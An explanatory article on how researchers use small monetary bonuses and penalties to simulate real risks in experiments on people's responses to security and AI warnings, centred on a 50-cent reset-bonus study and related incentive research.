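# Simulated monetary stakes in studies of how people respond to AI warnings

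## What are simulated stakes, and why do studies of warnings use them?

Simulated stakes are gains or losses that a researcher arranges in a study to stand in for real-world consequences. Studies of computer warnings use them because the real consequence might be a stolen password or a wiped disk. The stand-in is often a small sum of money that the participant can lose. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) describes an online experiment of this kind. A participant sees a pop-up box that lists a message's signer as "Unknown", with one button to view the message and another to decline it. The instructions tell her to decline such messages. If she clicks "yes" anyway, she loses the bonus of up to 50 cents that she has built up with earlier correct answers. On her own computer, the same click might let in malware, and she might lose her files.

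It is unclear how much people's efforts to protect 50 cents reveal about how they would protect family photographs. Busse and colleagues call their bonus a "symbolic proxy" for data loss and make no claim about how their results carry over to real risks. The question now applies beyond security software, because AI systems issue warnings of their own and researchers also use online workers and small payments to study how people respond to AI advice.

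### Warnings, refusals and errors

A warning is a message that an action or an AI output may be harmful or wrong, such as a browser's phishing alert or a chatbot's note that its answer may be unreliable. The person who sees it can override it. In a refusal, the AI system declines to do what the person asked. The person can't click through a refusal, but can rephrase the request, take it elsewhere or give up. Compliance means heeding a warning or accepting a refusal, for example by declining a flagged download or dropping a request. Ignoring a warning takes one click, while getting around a refusal takes some work, so a payment scheme designed around clicks may not suit a study of refusals.

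Warning systems and people both make two kinds of error. A miss lets a harmful item through, and a false alarm stops or flags a harmless one. The participant who opens the message from the unknown signer commits a miss; declining a properly signed message would have been a false alarm. Someone who declines everything never misses, so a high compliance rate can hide poor judgement. Busse and colleagues removed 60 participants from their data for answering "no" to every dialog. The security researcher Lorrie Cranor writes in *Real humans, simulated attacks* that designers need to test a warning in both risky and harmless situations, because a good warning stops the dangerous action without getting in the way of the safe one.

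### What happens after a wrong choice

Some studies use hypothetical stakes, meaning they only ask participants to imagine the consequences. Cranor describes password experiments in which participants read that attackers had compromised their email account. They then had to create a new password and treat it as they would a real one, but they lost nothing if it was weak.

Other studies pay everyone a flat sum and attach no consequence to any choice. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026), a review of how researchers pay participants in studies of human-AI decisions, quotes one paper that gave each participant $2.50 regardless of performance. People on flat pay can still have reasons to take care. For instance, online workers need good approval ratings to qualify for later jobs, and Busse's team admitted only workers with a rating of at least 95%.

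Pay can also depend on what the participant does. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, which Kaur and colleagues quote, participants earned 5 cents for a correct final prediction and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

The last arrangement looks the same to the participant, but the risk to the money is fictitious. The 50-cent experiment used this arrangement. The instructions said that an incorrect click might wipe out the bonus, and the on-screen total did fall to zero, but Busse and colleagues later offered the full 50 cents to everyone who had finished, on the principle of equal pay for equal work. They waited until all participants were done so that nobody still taking part could hear about the payment. Collecting it required a separate task, and only 12% of workers came back for it. A participant who believes the instructions faces the same choice, while deciding, as one whose money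 is really at risk. If she suspects the truth, her situation is closer to that of someone on flat pay.

In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022) argues that a study cannot measure trust if participants have nothing to lose. Miller starts from a definition on which trusting a machine means accepting vulnerability to what it does. An experiment on trust therefore needs some downside to misplaced trust, and participants must know about the downside and be able to choose whether to rely on the machine. A questionnaire captures only the trust that people report, and Miller points to experiments in which people's ratings did not match their actions. The downside can be a loss of money, but it can also be a loss of something else, such as time. In the earlier dialog experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, on which Busse's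 team built, participants who followed the instruction could finish early, so they stood to lose a few minutes.

### Realism, levels and rankings

Ecological validity is how closely a study's setting, task and consequences resemble the situation it is about. External validity is how far its result holds for other people, settings and consequences. Researchers often pursue ecological validity in the hope of getting external validity, but a study can have one without the other. The password scenario was imaginary, but Cranor reports that the passwords people created for it were similar to passwords for real accounts. A trial among the staff of one accounting firm could be realistic in every detail and still provide little evidence about anyone else.

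How much validity a study needs depends on what it is used to predict. An absolute prediction, such as what share of users will heed a new browser warning, requires a study in which people take roughly as much care as they do in ordinary life. A relative prediction, such as which of two warnings more users will heed, can still be correct if everybody in the study is far too careful or far too careless, provided the distortion affects both warnings about equally.

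Busse's paper contains a good illustration. Before adding a monetary bonus, the team reran part of Bravo-Lillo's experiment with the original software. They compared a plain dialog with a "swipe" dialog, which kept the "yes" button inactive until the user had moved the cursor across the key text. After one, three or twenty practice dialogs, the text changed and encouraged participants to click "no". The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper.

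| Practice dialogs | Plain, original | Plain, rerun | Swipe, original | Swipe, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Compliance was lower in the rerun in every condition, although not every difference was statistically significant. A forecast based on the original study would have overestimated compliance with the plain dialog after three practice rounds by 18 percentage points. The swipe dialog did better than the plain one in all three rows of both studies, but the size of its advantage changed. After one practice dialog, the advantage was 10 points in the original study and 27 in the rerun, and after twenty it was 34 points in the original and 22 in the rerun. Both samples came from the same crowdwork platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, so the move from a study to people's own computers could easily shift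 compliance levels by more than this.

A bonus can change how warning designs rank against each other, as well as how careful participants are overall. Suppose a warning works mainly by making inattentive people look at the text. Participants with a bonus to protect may already be reading it, in which case the study will show little benefit from a design that would help a great deal outside the study.

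### Why researchers use substitutes

The most obvious reason is ethical. Researchers cannot infect participants' computers to see who ignores the alert. *A Systematic Literature Review of Empirical Methods and Risk Representation* (Distler, Fassl and colleagues, 2021) explains that even observing real attacks is awkward, because a researcher who does not step in may be letting a participant come to harm for the sake of the data.

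Real threats are also rare. To catch enough of them, researchers have to log people's activity for long periods, which raises privacy and logistical problems. Cranor describes one such project, the Security Behavior Observatory, which had about 200 active participants with monitoring software on their home computers. In the same talk, Cranor describes an online experiment on security dialogs with 2,227 participants, in which the researchers decided when each person saw the suspicious dialog. But attacks in such experiments come far more often than in real life, which may make people more alert. Planting fake attacks in people's everyday activity would avoid the artificial setting, but Distler and colleagues note that participants might get used to them and ignore a real one.

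Security is also rarely people's main goal when they use a computer. They want to read a message or buy something, and the warning interrupts them. If a researcher mentions security, participants may start looking for it, an effect known as priming. The evidence on how much priming matters is mixed. Of the experiments that Distler and colleagues discuss, one with banking tasks and one on password creation found no effect. A third found a clear effect, with student developers more likely to attempt a secure solution if the researchers had told them to think about security.

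Some researchers use deception to avoid this problem. In a phishing study that Cranor recounts, participants came to a laboratory thinking the research was about online shopping. They bought paper clips from Amazon and answered questions about shopping, and then the researchers sent them a fake email about the order. Most fell for it. The 50-cent experiment had no cover task. Participants' whole job was to respond to dialogs, and the instructions specified which messages to accept, so a larger bonus would not have removed this difference between the studies.

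Money is a practical way to create stakes because a researcher can put a bonus at risk for a thousand strangers online, show them the loss at once and repay everyone afterwards. But security researchers were slow to adopt it. Distler and colleagues examined 284 papers with human participants from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2018, and found that few gave participants incentives to behave securely. Most experiments in that period simulated risk, usually through assigned tasks, prototypes and scenarios.

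### Pay in studies of human-AI decisions

Bonuses are much more common in research on how people make decisions with AI help. Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 papers in which crowd workers played the part of the decision-maker. Their search ended in November 2023, and they excluded studies that relied only on students or an organisation's own employees.

According to the review, 88 of the 97 papers described the components of a payment scheme. It reports that 47 of these mentioned base pay plus a bonus, 41 mentioned base pay only and 5 mentioned a bonus only, but those figures add up to 93. The 41 is probably the number of papers with just one component, either base pay or a bonus. The review also counts 83 papers with base pay and 52 with a bonus, so if 47 had both, then 36 had base pay alone and 5 had a bonus alone, which brings the total to 88. The review counts 8 papers with no mention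 of incentives, although subtracting 88 from 97 leaves 9. Perhaps one paper discussed incentives without describing a scheme.

According to the corrected figures, 36 of the 88 papers that described a payment scheme reported only base pay. Not all of the other 52 put money at stake on participants' decisions. Most bonuses depended on performance, usually accuracy, but some rewarded people for completing an optional survey, and others depended partly on luck. Only some of the performance schemes included a penalty.

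Researchers in 36 of the 97 papers said that they used or varied incentives for some purpose. (The match with the 36 base-pay papers is a coincidence.) Kaur and colleagues identify that purpose as largely ecological validity, in which they include aims as different as simulating stakes and getting participants to pay attention. These two aims can conflict. Real users are often distracted, so a bonus that makes participants concentrate may improve the data but make the situation less like the one being studied.

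Only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how incentives affected their results, and only five discussed how they had explained the payment scheme to participants. The few that deliberately varied the payment had mixed findings, though they also used different tasks and measured different things. One found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on AI, while another found that the amount at stake made no difference to people's trust in a model, at least within the small range it tested. Researchers seldom explained how they chose the size of a bonus, which is one reason Kaur and colleagues propose a framework for designing and reporting payment schemes.

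## How does a bonus that resets on error work, and what did it change?

A reset bonus grows with each correct response and falls to zero after a specified error. Busse and colleagues added one to an existing task in which participants had no money to lose, and several oddities of their experiment come from that task.

### The task before the bonus

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) wanted to find dialog designs that make people look at the line of text that matters. One was the swipe dialog. Another, the type dialog, made users retype the line before the "yes" button would work.

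In two of the researchers' three experiments, participants had reason to think their own computers were at risk. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers a flat $1 to review three online games. They secretly ran the third game's website, and in one experiment it displayed an imitation Windows dialog asking to install a plugin. Some participants saw Microsoft as the publisher and others saw "Miicr0s0ft". With a plain dialog, 63% agreed to install the genuine version and 61% the suspicious one, so the publisher's name made almost no difference. With the type dialog, the figures were 60% and 32%.

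That ruse works only once per person, because someone who sees the same dialog twenty times will realise that the study is about the dialog. The researchers also wanted to study habituation, the decline in response to a warning after repeated exposure, so they dropped the security setting for their third experiment. They paid participants a flat 50 cents to answer as many pop-up dialogs as they could in five minutes. At first only the "yes" button worked, and the key line showed the number of dialogs answered so far. After 150 seconds the "no" button became active, and the line changed to an instruction to press it to finish early. Only 14% of people with a plain dialog did so at the first opportunity, compared with 58% for swipe and 73% for type. In the plain group, 61% never pressed it, and they received the same 50 cents as everyone else. One participant reported carrying on because the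 task was fun.

Everyone in that experiment had seen many dialogs before the text changed, so the results could not show how attention declines from the start. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added groups with much less practice. Without an attention-grabbing design, the share of people who responded to the change fell by a factor of three as habituation increased, but it did not fall with the two designs that forced people to interact with the key line.

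Busse and colleagues kept from the earlier work the groups with one, three and twenty practice dialogs and the plain and swipe designs. They objected that a wrong click in that work had barely any consequences.

### The rules of the 50-cent experiment

Busse's team began with what happens on a real computer. A user who clicks through a needless warning gets to the website or program she wanted, while one who clicks through a justified warning may end up with malware. A user who heeds a warning stays safe, but if the warning was needless, she has given something up for no benefit. The researchers translated these outcomes into changes in a bonus:

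| Message signed by | Participant accepts | Participant declines |
|---|---|---|
| University of Bonn | Bonus grows by 2.5 or 10 cents, up to 50 cents | No change |
| "Unknown" (called "unsigned" below) | Bonus falls to zero | No change |

Participants saw an inspirational quote when they accepted a signed message. Their current bonus was always visible in a corner of the screen, except in a comparison condition that had neither a bonus nor a counter. The study had 18 groups, one for each combination of three bonus conditions, three amounts of practice and two dialog designs.

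Participants answered one, three or twenty signed dialogs as practice, then 41 test dialogs. Busse's team chose 2.5 cents so that people with twenty practice dialogs could reach the 50-cent cap just as practice ended. They added the 10-cent condition to see whether people with one or three practice dialogs would behave differently.

The first test dialog was always unsigned. After that, each dialog had a 50% chance of being unsigned for participants who had one practice dialog, and a 25% chance for those who had three. Participants who had twenty practice dialogs saw two more unsigned ones, in positions 21 and 41. The researchers wanted unsigned dialogs to appear in the test about as often as practice had led participants to expect.

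They recruited 1,800 people and removed 564, almost a third, which left 1,236. Of those removed, 504 had failed to answer every dialog because of timeouts, and the other 60 were the participants who had declined everything.

### What the bonus changed

Busse and colleagues calculated the share of each participant's choices that were non-compliant, meaning the person accepted an unsigned message. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature of the experiment raised or lowered this share, holding the other features constant. The baseline was a participant with one practice dialog, a plain design and no bonus.

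| Feature | Change in non-compliant share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three practice dialogs | +0.03 | −0.04 to +0.10 |
| Twenty practice dialogs | +0.16 | +0.09 to +0.23 |
| Bonus of 2.5 cents per dialog | −0.12 | −0.18 to −0.07 |
| Bonus of 10 cents per dialog | −0.14 | −0.20 to −0.09 |
| Swipe design | −0.03 | −0.10 to +0.04 |
| Three practice dialogs and swipe together | −0.01 | −0.11 to +0.10 |
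| Twenty practice dialogs and swipe together | −0.15 | −0.26 to −0.03 |

The two bonuses lowered non-compliance by 12 and 14 percentage points. Busse and colleagues conclude that a larger gain per click has a greater effect, but the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The regression compares each bonus with no bonus, not with the other bonus.

Twenty practice dialogs raised non-compliance by 16 points when the dialog was plain. The last row is an interaction, an extra effect that appears only when two features occur together. It almost cancels the 16 points, so participants who had swiped through twenty practice dialogs did about as well as those who had seen only one. The best-fitting model had no interaction between the bonus and the swipe design, so there is no sign that money changed the swipe dialog's advantage over the plain one. However, an experiment with only two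 designs is a weak test of whether bonuses distort how designs rank.

The denominator of these shares is less clear. Busse and colleagues write that they divided non-compliant choices by "all possible choices". But participants with twenty practice dialogs met only three unsigned messages among the 41 test dialogs, so their non-compliant share of all test choices could not have exceeded 7%, and an increase of 16 points would be impossible. The researchers presumably divided by the number of unsigned dialogs instead. If so, one mistake counted for a third of the score for participants with twenty practice dialogs, but only about a twentieth for those with one. Most participants who ever lost their bonus lost it at the first unsigned dialog, and that dialog weighed far more heavily in the twenty-dialog groups. Some of the 16 points may come from this weighting rather than from habituation.

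The comparison between participants with and without a bonus mixes the effect of money with the effect of immediate feedback. Participants with a bonus had a counter that fell to zero when they made a mistake. Those without one saw another inspirational quote, with no indication on the screen of the mistake. Another group with a counter of worthless points would have helped to separate the two effects.

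The researchers also asked whether losing more money made people more careful afterwards. They compared the size of each participant's first loss with the number of later clicks that did not cause another loss. Kendall's tau, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.13, which is statistically significant but weak. This association could arise without any learning. After twenty practice dialogs, participants who had accepted every message held 50 cents when the first unsigned one arrived, and then had only two more chances to make a mistake. Those with one practice dialog held 2.5 or 10 cents and had about twenty more chances. Because the researchers pooled everyone who had a bonus, large first losses would tend to go with few later ones.

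### Where the text and the tables disagree

The written account of these results sometimes contradicts the tables. Busse and colleagues write that both three and twenty practice dialogs significantly increased *compliant* clicks, but their table shows an increase in *non-compliant* clicks, and only after twenty dialogs. The table makes more sense, since they attribute the change to participants getting used to accepting dialogs quickly.

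They also write that the swipe design significantly reduced non-compliance. In the table, its effect after one practice dialog is only 3 points, and the confidence interval includes zero. The reduction is significant only as an extra effect after twenty practice dialogs. The regression therefore provides no good evidence that swiping helps people who are new to a dialog, although someone who read only the text would expect it to.

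A third contradiction is that Busse and colleagues remark that attention seemed to be better with no bonus than with a low one, even though the 2.5-cent bonus cut non-compliance by 12 points. The remark appears to come from a separate table of how soon participants first accepted an unsigned message. After one practice dialog, the median participant did so at dialog 4.5 without a bonus, at dialog 3 with the 2.5-cent bonus and at dialog 16 with the 10-cent bonus. After three practice dialogs, the medians were 32, 23 and 36. After twenty, the median participant without a bonus accepted one at dialog 21, the first opportunity, while the median participant with either bonus never did. The low bonus did worse than no bonus in the first two comparisons and much better in the third. Someone can also make one mistake early and few afterwards, so the regression, which uses all of a participant's choices,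 is better evidence about overall care.

In a smaller slip, the researchers write in one passage that the bonus disappears after an incorrect "no". Everywhere else, including the label of their screenshot, it disappears after an incorrect "yes", and declining carries no penalty.

Busse and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment lacked a primary task, that minutes of rapid clicking are a poor substitute for habituation that builds up over a longer period, and that calibrating cents against real risk is an open problem. They also advertised the bonus experiment at 50 cents and the rerun of the original at $1, which might have attracted different workers, so they advise against comparing the two directly.

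### When it pays to click without reading

The payment rules make it possible to calculate what a participant who cares only about money should do. The calculation assumes she believes the rules, although the threatened loss was fictitious.

Suppose she is about to accept a dialog without reading it. Let *g* be the gain from accepting a signed message, *B* the bonus she has built up, and *p* the probability that the message is unsigned. She gains *g* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *B* with probability *p*, so her average gain is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pB*. Declining leaves her bonus unchanged. Accepting unread is therefore better than declining unread only if

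*p* < *g* / (*g* + *B*).

With a gain of 2.5 cents and a balance of 25 cents, the break-even probability is 2.5/27.5, or about 9%. With a gain of 10 cents and a balance of 40 cents, it is 10/50, or 20%. At the 50-cent cap she has nothing more to gain, so accepting a message unread never pays if there is any chance that it is unsigned.

The larger bonus permits more carelessness in this example because a balance of 40 cents represents only four correct acceptances at 10 cents each, while 25 cents represents ten at 2.5 cents. If she has made *k* correct acceptances since her last loss and is still below the cap, her balance is *k* times *g*, and the break-even probability simplifies to 1/(*k* + 1), which doesn't depend on the size of the gain. Paying four times as much per dialog therefore doesn't change the threshold after a given number of acceptances, but it brings her to the cap four times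 as fast.

The following table applies this to the first unsigned dialog, assuming that the participant accepted all her practice dialogs:

| Practice dialogs | Balance at 2.5 cents per dialog | Balance at 10 cents per dialog | Break-even probability | Unsigned share in the rest of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 cents | 10 cents | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 7.5 cents | 30 cents | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 50 cents | 50 cents | 0% | 5% |

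With one or three practice dialogs, the break-even probability equals the chance that each later dialog is unsigned. A participant who somehow knew that chance and applied it to the current dialog would have expected to earn the same by accepting or declining it unread. So these participants had little financial reason to be careful when most first losses happened. In the one-dialog group on the low bonus, a mistake cost 2.5 cents.

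She can also read the dialog, which takes a little effort. Compared with accepting unread, reading saves her *pB* on average, because she avoids the loss when the message is unsigned. Compared with declining unread, it earns her (1 − *p*)*g* on average, because she collects the gain when the message is signed. Reading is her best choice only if both amounts are worth more to her than the effort, so the size of the bonus matters. At a 25% chance of an unsigned message and after three practice dialogs, avoiding the loss is worth about 1.9 cents with the low bonus and 7.5 cents with the high one.

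Once the bonus reaches its 50-cent cap, a participant earns no more by reading messages than by declining them unread. The most profitable strategy is then to press "no" on everything and keep the money. In the twenty-dialog groups, a participant could reach the cap just as the test began, decline all 41 remaining messages without reading them and finish with a perfect record. The researchers would not have removed her, because she had accepted the practice dialogs. This strategy could account for some of the good performance in those groups. To check, researchers would need to know how often people declined *signed* messages, but the regression covers only the opposite mistake.

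Few participants will have calculated any of this, and Busse and colleagues did not tell them how many messages would be unsigned. But the rules still influence behaviour if people learn from the counter. After a few minutes, participants can notice that answering "no" never loses them money and that answering "yes" no longer earns them any.

### Losses that participants can earn back

The break-even rule is based on only the next dialog, but a participant is paid her final balance. After a reset, she needs 20 correct acceptances at 2.5 cents each, or 5 at 10 cents each, to get back to the cap. If enough signed dialogs remain for her to do this, the reset doesn't reduce her final pay.

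Under the 10-cent bonus, a participant could recover from a mistake during most of the test. After three practice dialogs, three out of four later messages were signed on average, so she could make up any loss in about seven dialogs. She could click "yes" on everything for thirty dialogs, read the last eleven carefully and still expect to finish with 50 cents. With the 2.5-cent bonus, she would need about 27 dialogs, so she could usually recover from mistakes in the first third of the test, but later ones would reduce her final bonus. If she had seen only one practice dialog, she might not recover even from an error on the first test dialog, because she needed 20 signed messages and could expect only about 20 among the remaining 40.

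In the twenty-dialog groups, the unsigned messages appeared at fixed positions, so the cost of each mistake can be calculated. On the 2.5-cent bonus, accepting the unsigned message in position 1 cost nothing if the participant made no other mistakes, because 38 signed messages followed. The same mistake in position 21 left her with 19 signed messages and a final bonus of 47.5 cents, a loss of 2.5 cents. In position 41, the last dialog, it cost her all 50 cents. A real user might have installed the same malware by accepting the message at any of these positions.

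The final payouts suggest that many participants did recover. In all four groups that combined a bonus with one or three practice dialogs, at least half of the participants lost their bonus at some point. Yet the median final payout was 50 cents whether participants with a bonus answered "very", "a little" or "no" when Busse and colleagues asked if it had made them read more carefully. The size of a participant's first loss had almost no correlation with their final payout (tau 0.05, not significant).

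Participants did not know there would be 41 test dialogs. They saw a countdown and an instruction to answer as many as they could, so they could only guess whether they had time to rebuild the bonus after an error. People may also dislike seeing a counter fall to zero, even if they expect to refill it. For both reasons, the bonus may have worked better than the final payouts alone suggest. But describing the stake as "50 cents" overstates what most errors cost.

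The reset also leaves a participant with no bonus to protect just after a loss. At a balance of zero, the break-even probability is 100%, so she risks no money by accepting without reading until she has earned something again. Someone whose computer has just caught a virus, by contrast, probably still has bank and email accounts to protect. A researcher could make the loss permanent, more like a wiped disk, by closing the bonus after the first error, but participants would then have no money at stake for the rest of the session.

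### A fixed deduction for each error

A simpler alternative is to subtract the same amount, *d*, for each unsigned message that a participant accepts. The break-even probability is then *g*/(*g* + *d*), which doesn't depend on how well she has done so far. With a gain of 2.5 cents and a deduction of 25 cents, it is about 9% for every dialog.

An early mistake then reduces final pay by as much as a late one, as long as the balance has neither a ceiling nor a floor. A ceiling would again let participants make up for an early mistake. A floor is hard to avoid, because researchers cannot easily collect money from someone whose balance is negative, so they usually give participants an opening balance large enough to absorb several errors.

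The size of the deduction needs as much thought as the size of the bonus. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment, participants earned 5 cents for a correct prediction and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Someone who guessed and was right half the time would still have made 1.5 cents per prediction on average. The payments gave participants a reason to be accurate but little reason to fear an error.

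The reset rule's advantage over a fixed deduction is that its penalty grows with what the participant has accumulated, much as a disk failure is worse for someone with ten years of photographs than for someone with a new laptop. A fixed deduction better matches harms that are roughly the same each time, such as an hour spent removing unwanted software. It is also the better choice if the aim is only to make every warning in a session matter equally.

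### One random attack at the end

The European Commission's research centre used a different arrangement in a laboratory in Spain. Rodríguez-Priego and van Bavel (2016), in *The Effect of Warning Messages on Secure Behaviour Online*, gave 600 people money to spend in a mock online shop. Participants received a fixed fee for turning up and a variable sum, part of which they could lose in a simulated cyberattack. *Framing Effects on Online Security Behavior* (2020) describes 120 of these participants in more detail.

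Each shopper made five security decisions while buying a desktop wallpaper. Even someone who did everything safely had a 5% chance of an attack. Choosing an insecure connection, choosing an untrusted vendor and failing to log out each added 12 percentage points. A weak password and giving away unnecessary personal details could each add up to 12 more, so the highest possible chance was 65%. After the shopping and a final questionnaire, the researchers told participants their accumulated probability, and a random draw determined whether the attack took place.

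The instructions explained that risky behaviour would make an attack more likely, but not which decisions counted or by how much. The researchers considered this more realistic, since real shoppers don't know this either. It also meant that participants had no counter to learn from. A shopper who had taken every risk still had a 35% chance of losing nothing, and one who had taken none could still lose money. Participants also could not earn the money back, because the draw came at the end.

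In this design, being careful took time or money. The secure connection took 60 seconds and required a password, while the insecure one was instant. The wallpaper cost €2 from the trusted vendor and was free from the other. Assuming that unspent money counted towards pay, spending €2 to avoid a 12% risk of attack was worthwhile only if the attack would cost more than about €16.70, since 12% of €16.70 is €2. Participants didn't know the risk was 12%, but they had to decide how much safety was worth to them, unlike participants in the 50-cent experiment who had reached the cap.

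The 120 shoppers in the 2020 paper each received one of two warnings: a gain message that they could win the maximum amount if they navigated safely, or a loss message that they could lose part of their money if they didn't. The average chance of an attack was 33% for shoppers with the gain message and 28% for those with the loss message, a statistically significant difference. The gap was widest in everyday shopping choices. For example, 30% chose the untrusted vendor after the gain message and 17% after the loss message, although no single decision differed significantly.

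All 120 participants chose the secure connection. The paper attributes this to their having just read the security message. Losing 60 seconds may also matter little to someone who has travelled to a laboratory and has nothing else to do there. In either case, that decision could not reveal any difference between the warnings.

The researchers then ran a similar task online. *Nudging Online Security Behaviour with Warning Messages* (van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego, 2016) reports the results from 5,065 people in five European countries. The loss message had been more effective than the gain message among 120 people in a laboratory, but it was no more effective in this much larger sample with a similar incentive. Each message still improved on a plain reminder in some respects.

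Two other messages in the online experiment described the monetary risk in numbers. One warned that 1 in 10 people who navigated unsafely would lose 90% of their money, and the other that 9 in 10 would lose 10%. The average loss is 9% in both cases. The researchers had expected the near-certain small loss to make people more careful, but it made no difference. This result is consistent with people weighing average losses, as in the break-even calculation, but also with people skimming past the numbers.

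The online experiment also makes a rare comparison between a monetary threat and a threat to the participant's own computer. One of the warnings said that unsafe behaviour could compromise personal data or introduce a virus. Of the people who saw it, 66% dropped out, compared with 62% of those who saw the plain reminder and 58% of those who saw the gain or loss messages, which mentioned money. Van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego suggest that the most cautious people may have left when they read about the virus, so the study may understate how well that warning works. A stake can therefore affect who finishes a study as well as how they behave in it. Small sums of money seem to have an advantage here because they don't frighten people away.

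### What free declining leaves out

Busse and colleagues acknowledge that in daily life people often experience a blocked goal as an immediate loss. They still treated declining as neutral, partly because the setting was already artificial. A participant below the cap who declined a signed message missed out on 2.5 or 10 cents, but she kept what she had, and the only content she missed was a quotation. On her own computer, declining might have kept her from opening a colleague's file or joining a meeting.

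The break-even formula can include this cost. If declining a harmless message costs her an amount *h*, accepting unread is better than declining unread whenever *p* is below (*g* + *h*)/(*g* + *h* + *B*). With a gain of 2.5 cents and a balance of 25 cents, a cost of 5 cents raises the break-even probability from 9% to 23%. Someone who has good reason to decline in the experiment might therefore reasonably click through at home. An experiment without this cost is likely to overestimate how often people comply.

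When declining carries no penalty, it is also harder to tell good judgement from general reluctance. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments with the games website by comparing responses to harmless and suspicious requests. In one experiment, the dialog asked for permission to access files. When people had to wait five seconds before they could agree, 27% granted the suspicious request and 36% the harmless one. With a ten-second wait, the figures fell to 19% and 24%. The longer wait made people less likely to grant either request, so measuring only the suspicious one would have made the change look like an improvement. The researchers concluded that the extra five seconds did not appear to be valuable.

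The reset bonus could also have made participants decline more messages of every kind for fear of losing money. Their non-compliance would then have fallen even if they were no better at telling signed from unsigned messages. The median payout of 50 cents means that most people with a bonus accepted a fair number of signed messages, so indiscriminate refusal can't fully explain the result. But on the 10-cent bonus, just five acceptances earned the full amount. The swipe design also makes it harder to rule out indiscriminate refusal, because participants had to swipe before they could accept but could decline at once.

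Participants may also not have realised that declining a message carried no penalty. The only warning in the instructions was that "an incorrect click may wipe out your entire bonus", which could also refer to declining a signed message. Someone who read it that way would have had reason to read every dialog, even at the cap. The wording may therefore have encouraged more careful reading than the actual rules would have, at least until participants declined a signed message and saw that the counter did not change.

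The right level of caution also depends on the base rate, the share of messages that are harmful, so adding a cost for declining would not solve everything. In the bonus experiment, the base rate ranged from about 7% to about half of the test dialogs. At home, a person might see only 1 harmful message in 1,000. If she gains 2.5 cents from each harmless message she accepts, accepting messages unread pays better on average until she has about $25 to lose, even if declining is free. The largest balance in the experiment was 50 cents.

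## Does the money have to be real, and do participants have to believe it?

Researchers can make an imaginary stake as large as they like at no extra cost. An imaginary loss of $5,000, for example, is closer than one of 50 cents to what a stolen bank password might cost. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky defended imaginary gambles on the assumption that people often know how they would behave if the choice were real. Economists have since tested that assumption many times, though mostly with lotteries and puzzles rather than warnings.

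### Large stakes, real and imagined

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave people ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or 10 cents. The chance of the higher prize in both lotteries rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about average winnings would pick the safer lottery four times and then switch. Anyone who picks it more often gives up some money, on average, to avoid risk.

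The researchers then multiplied every prize by 20, 50 or 90. In the largest version, the riskier lottery paid $346.50 or $9. Some participants made the choices for imaginary money, some for cash and many for both. At the end of each cash round, the researchers picked one of the ten choices at random and paid out the result.

Everyone who played for large cash prizes in this experiment had already made the same choices for small ones, so practice could have changed their answers. Holt and Laury (2005) therefore ran a new experiment that included 168 students who each saw only one version. The table gives the average number of safe choices out of ten.

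| Size of prizes | Real, 2002 | Imaginary, 2002 | Real, 2005 | Imaginary, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | – | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 20 times | 6.0 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| 50 times | 6.8 | 5.1 | – | – |
| 90 times | 7.2 | 5.3 | – | – |

People became more cautious as real prizes grew, but they hardly reacted to the size of imaginary ones. The last two rows come from only 19 and 18 people, but the 2005 experiment found the same pattern for prizes 20 times the original.

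In lotteries with prizes of a few dollars, it made almost no difference whether the money was real. If warnings work like these lotteries, a study with a 50-cent bonus will underestimate how careful people are when they know they could lose something valuable, and asking participants to imagine losing $5,000 won't correct the error. But people in a lottery are told the odds, while someone who clicks through a warning at home may not think she is risking anything, in which case the value of her files won't make her careful.

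In a different set of lotteries, large imaginary stakes predicted behaviour under large real stakes better than small real stakes did. Gneezy (2026) describes this experiment, which he and others published in 2025, in *Experimental methods*, a critical review of the customs of experimental economics. It was on the Allais paradox, in which people's choices between lotteries contradict the standard theory of rational choice, and the contradictions became more common as the stakes rose. In Holt and Laury's first experiment, small real prizes and imaginary prizes 90 times as large predicted choices under large real prizes about equally badly (5.2 and 5.3 safe choices, against 7.2 for the large real prizes). A researcher who can't afford large stakes therefore has no general rule for choosing between a small real sum and a large imaginary one.

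### Errors that effort can fix

For tasks that have right answers, unlike lotteries, the question is whether people perform better for money. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied performance pay. The most common result was no change in average performance, although higher pay often made people's answers less scattered.

Money helped most on tasks where extra effort improves performance. Trying harder helps people recall information but does little to help them recognise it. In one study, people had to remember 28 procedures that an accountant might look for in an audit. Those who earned 10 cents per item, with a $5 bonus for each of the top five scorers, recalled 12.0 on average, compared with 9.8 for people on a flat fee. When participants only had to recognise the procedures on a list, the scores were 16.3 with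 the incentives and 15.8 with the flat fee.

Camerer and Hogarth also cite a wider review, by Bonner, Young and Hastie, which found that incentives often helped in detection tasks such as spotting typing errors. The 50-cent experiment was close to a detection task, since participants only had to keep looking at the signer. A bonus should work in such a task, so its success there is weak evidence that a bonus would improve harder judgements about warnings.

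Camerer and Hogarth also found that introducing performance pay had an effect more often than increasing it did. The two bonuses in the 50-cent experiment fit this pattern, since their effects were almost the same.

These studies don't show what would happen if the stakes were very large. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered questions without performance pay. For a second set, the researchers randomly offered either a normal laboratory bonus of up to $1.30 or one of up to $130, more than the median student's monthly income.

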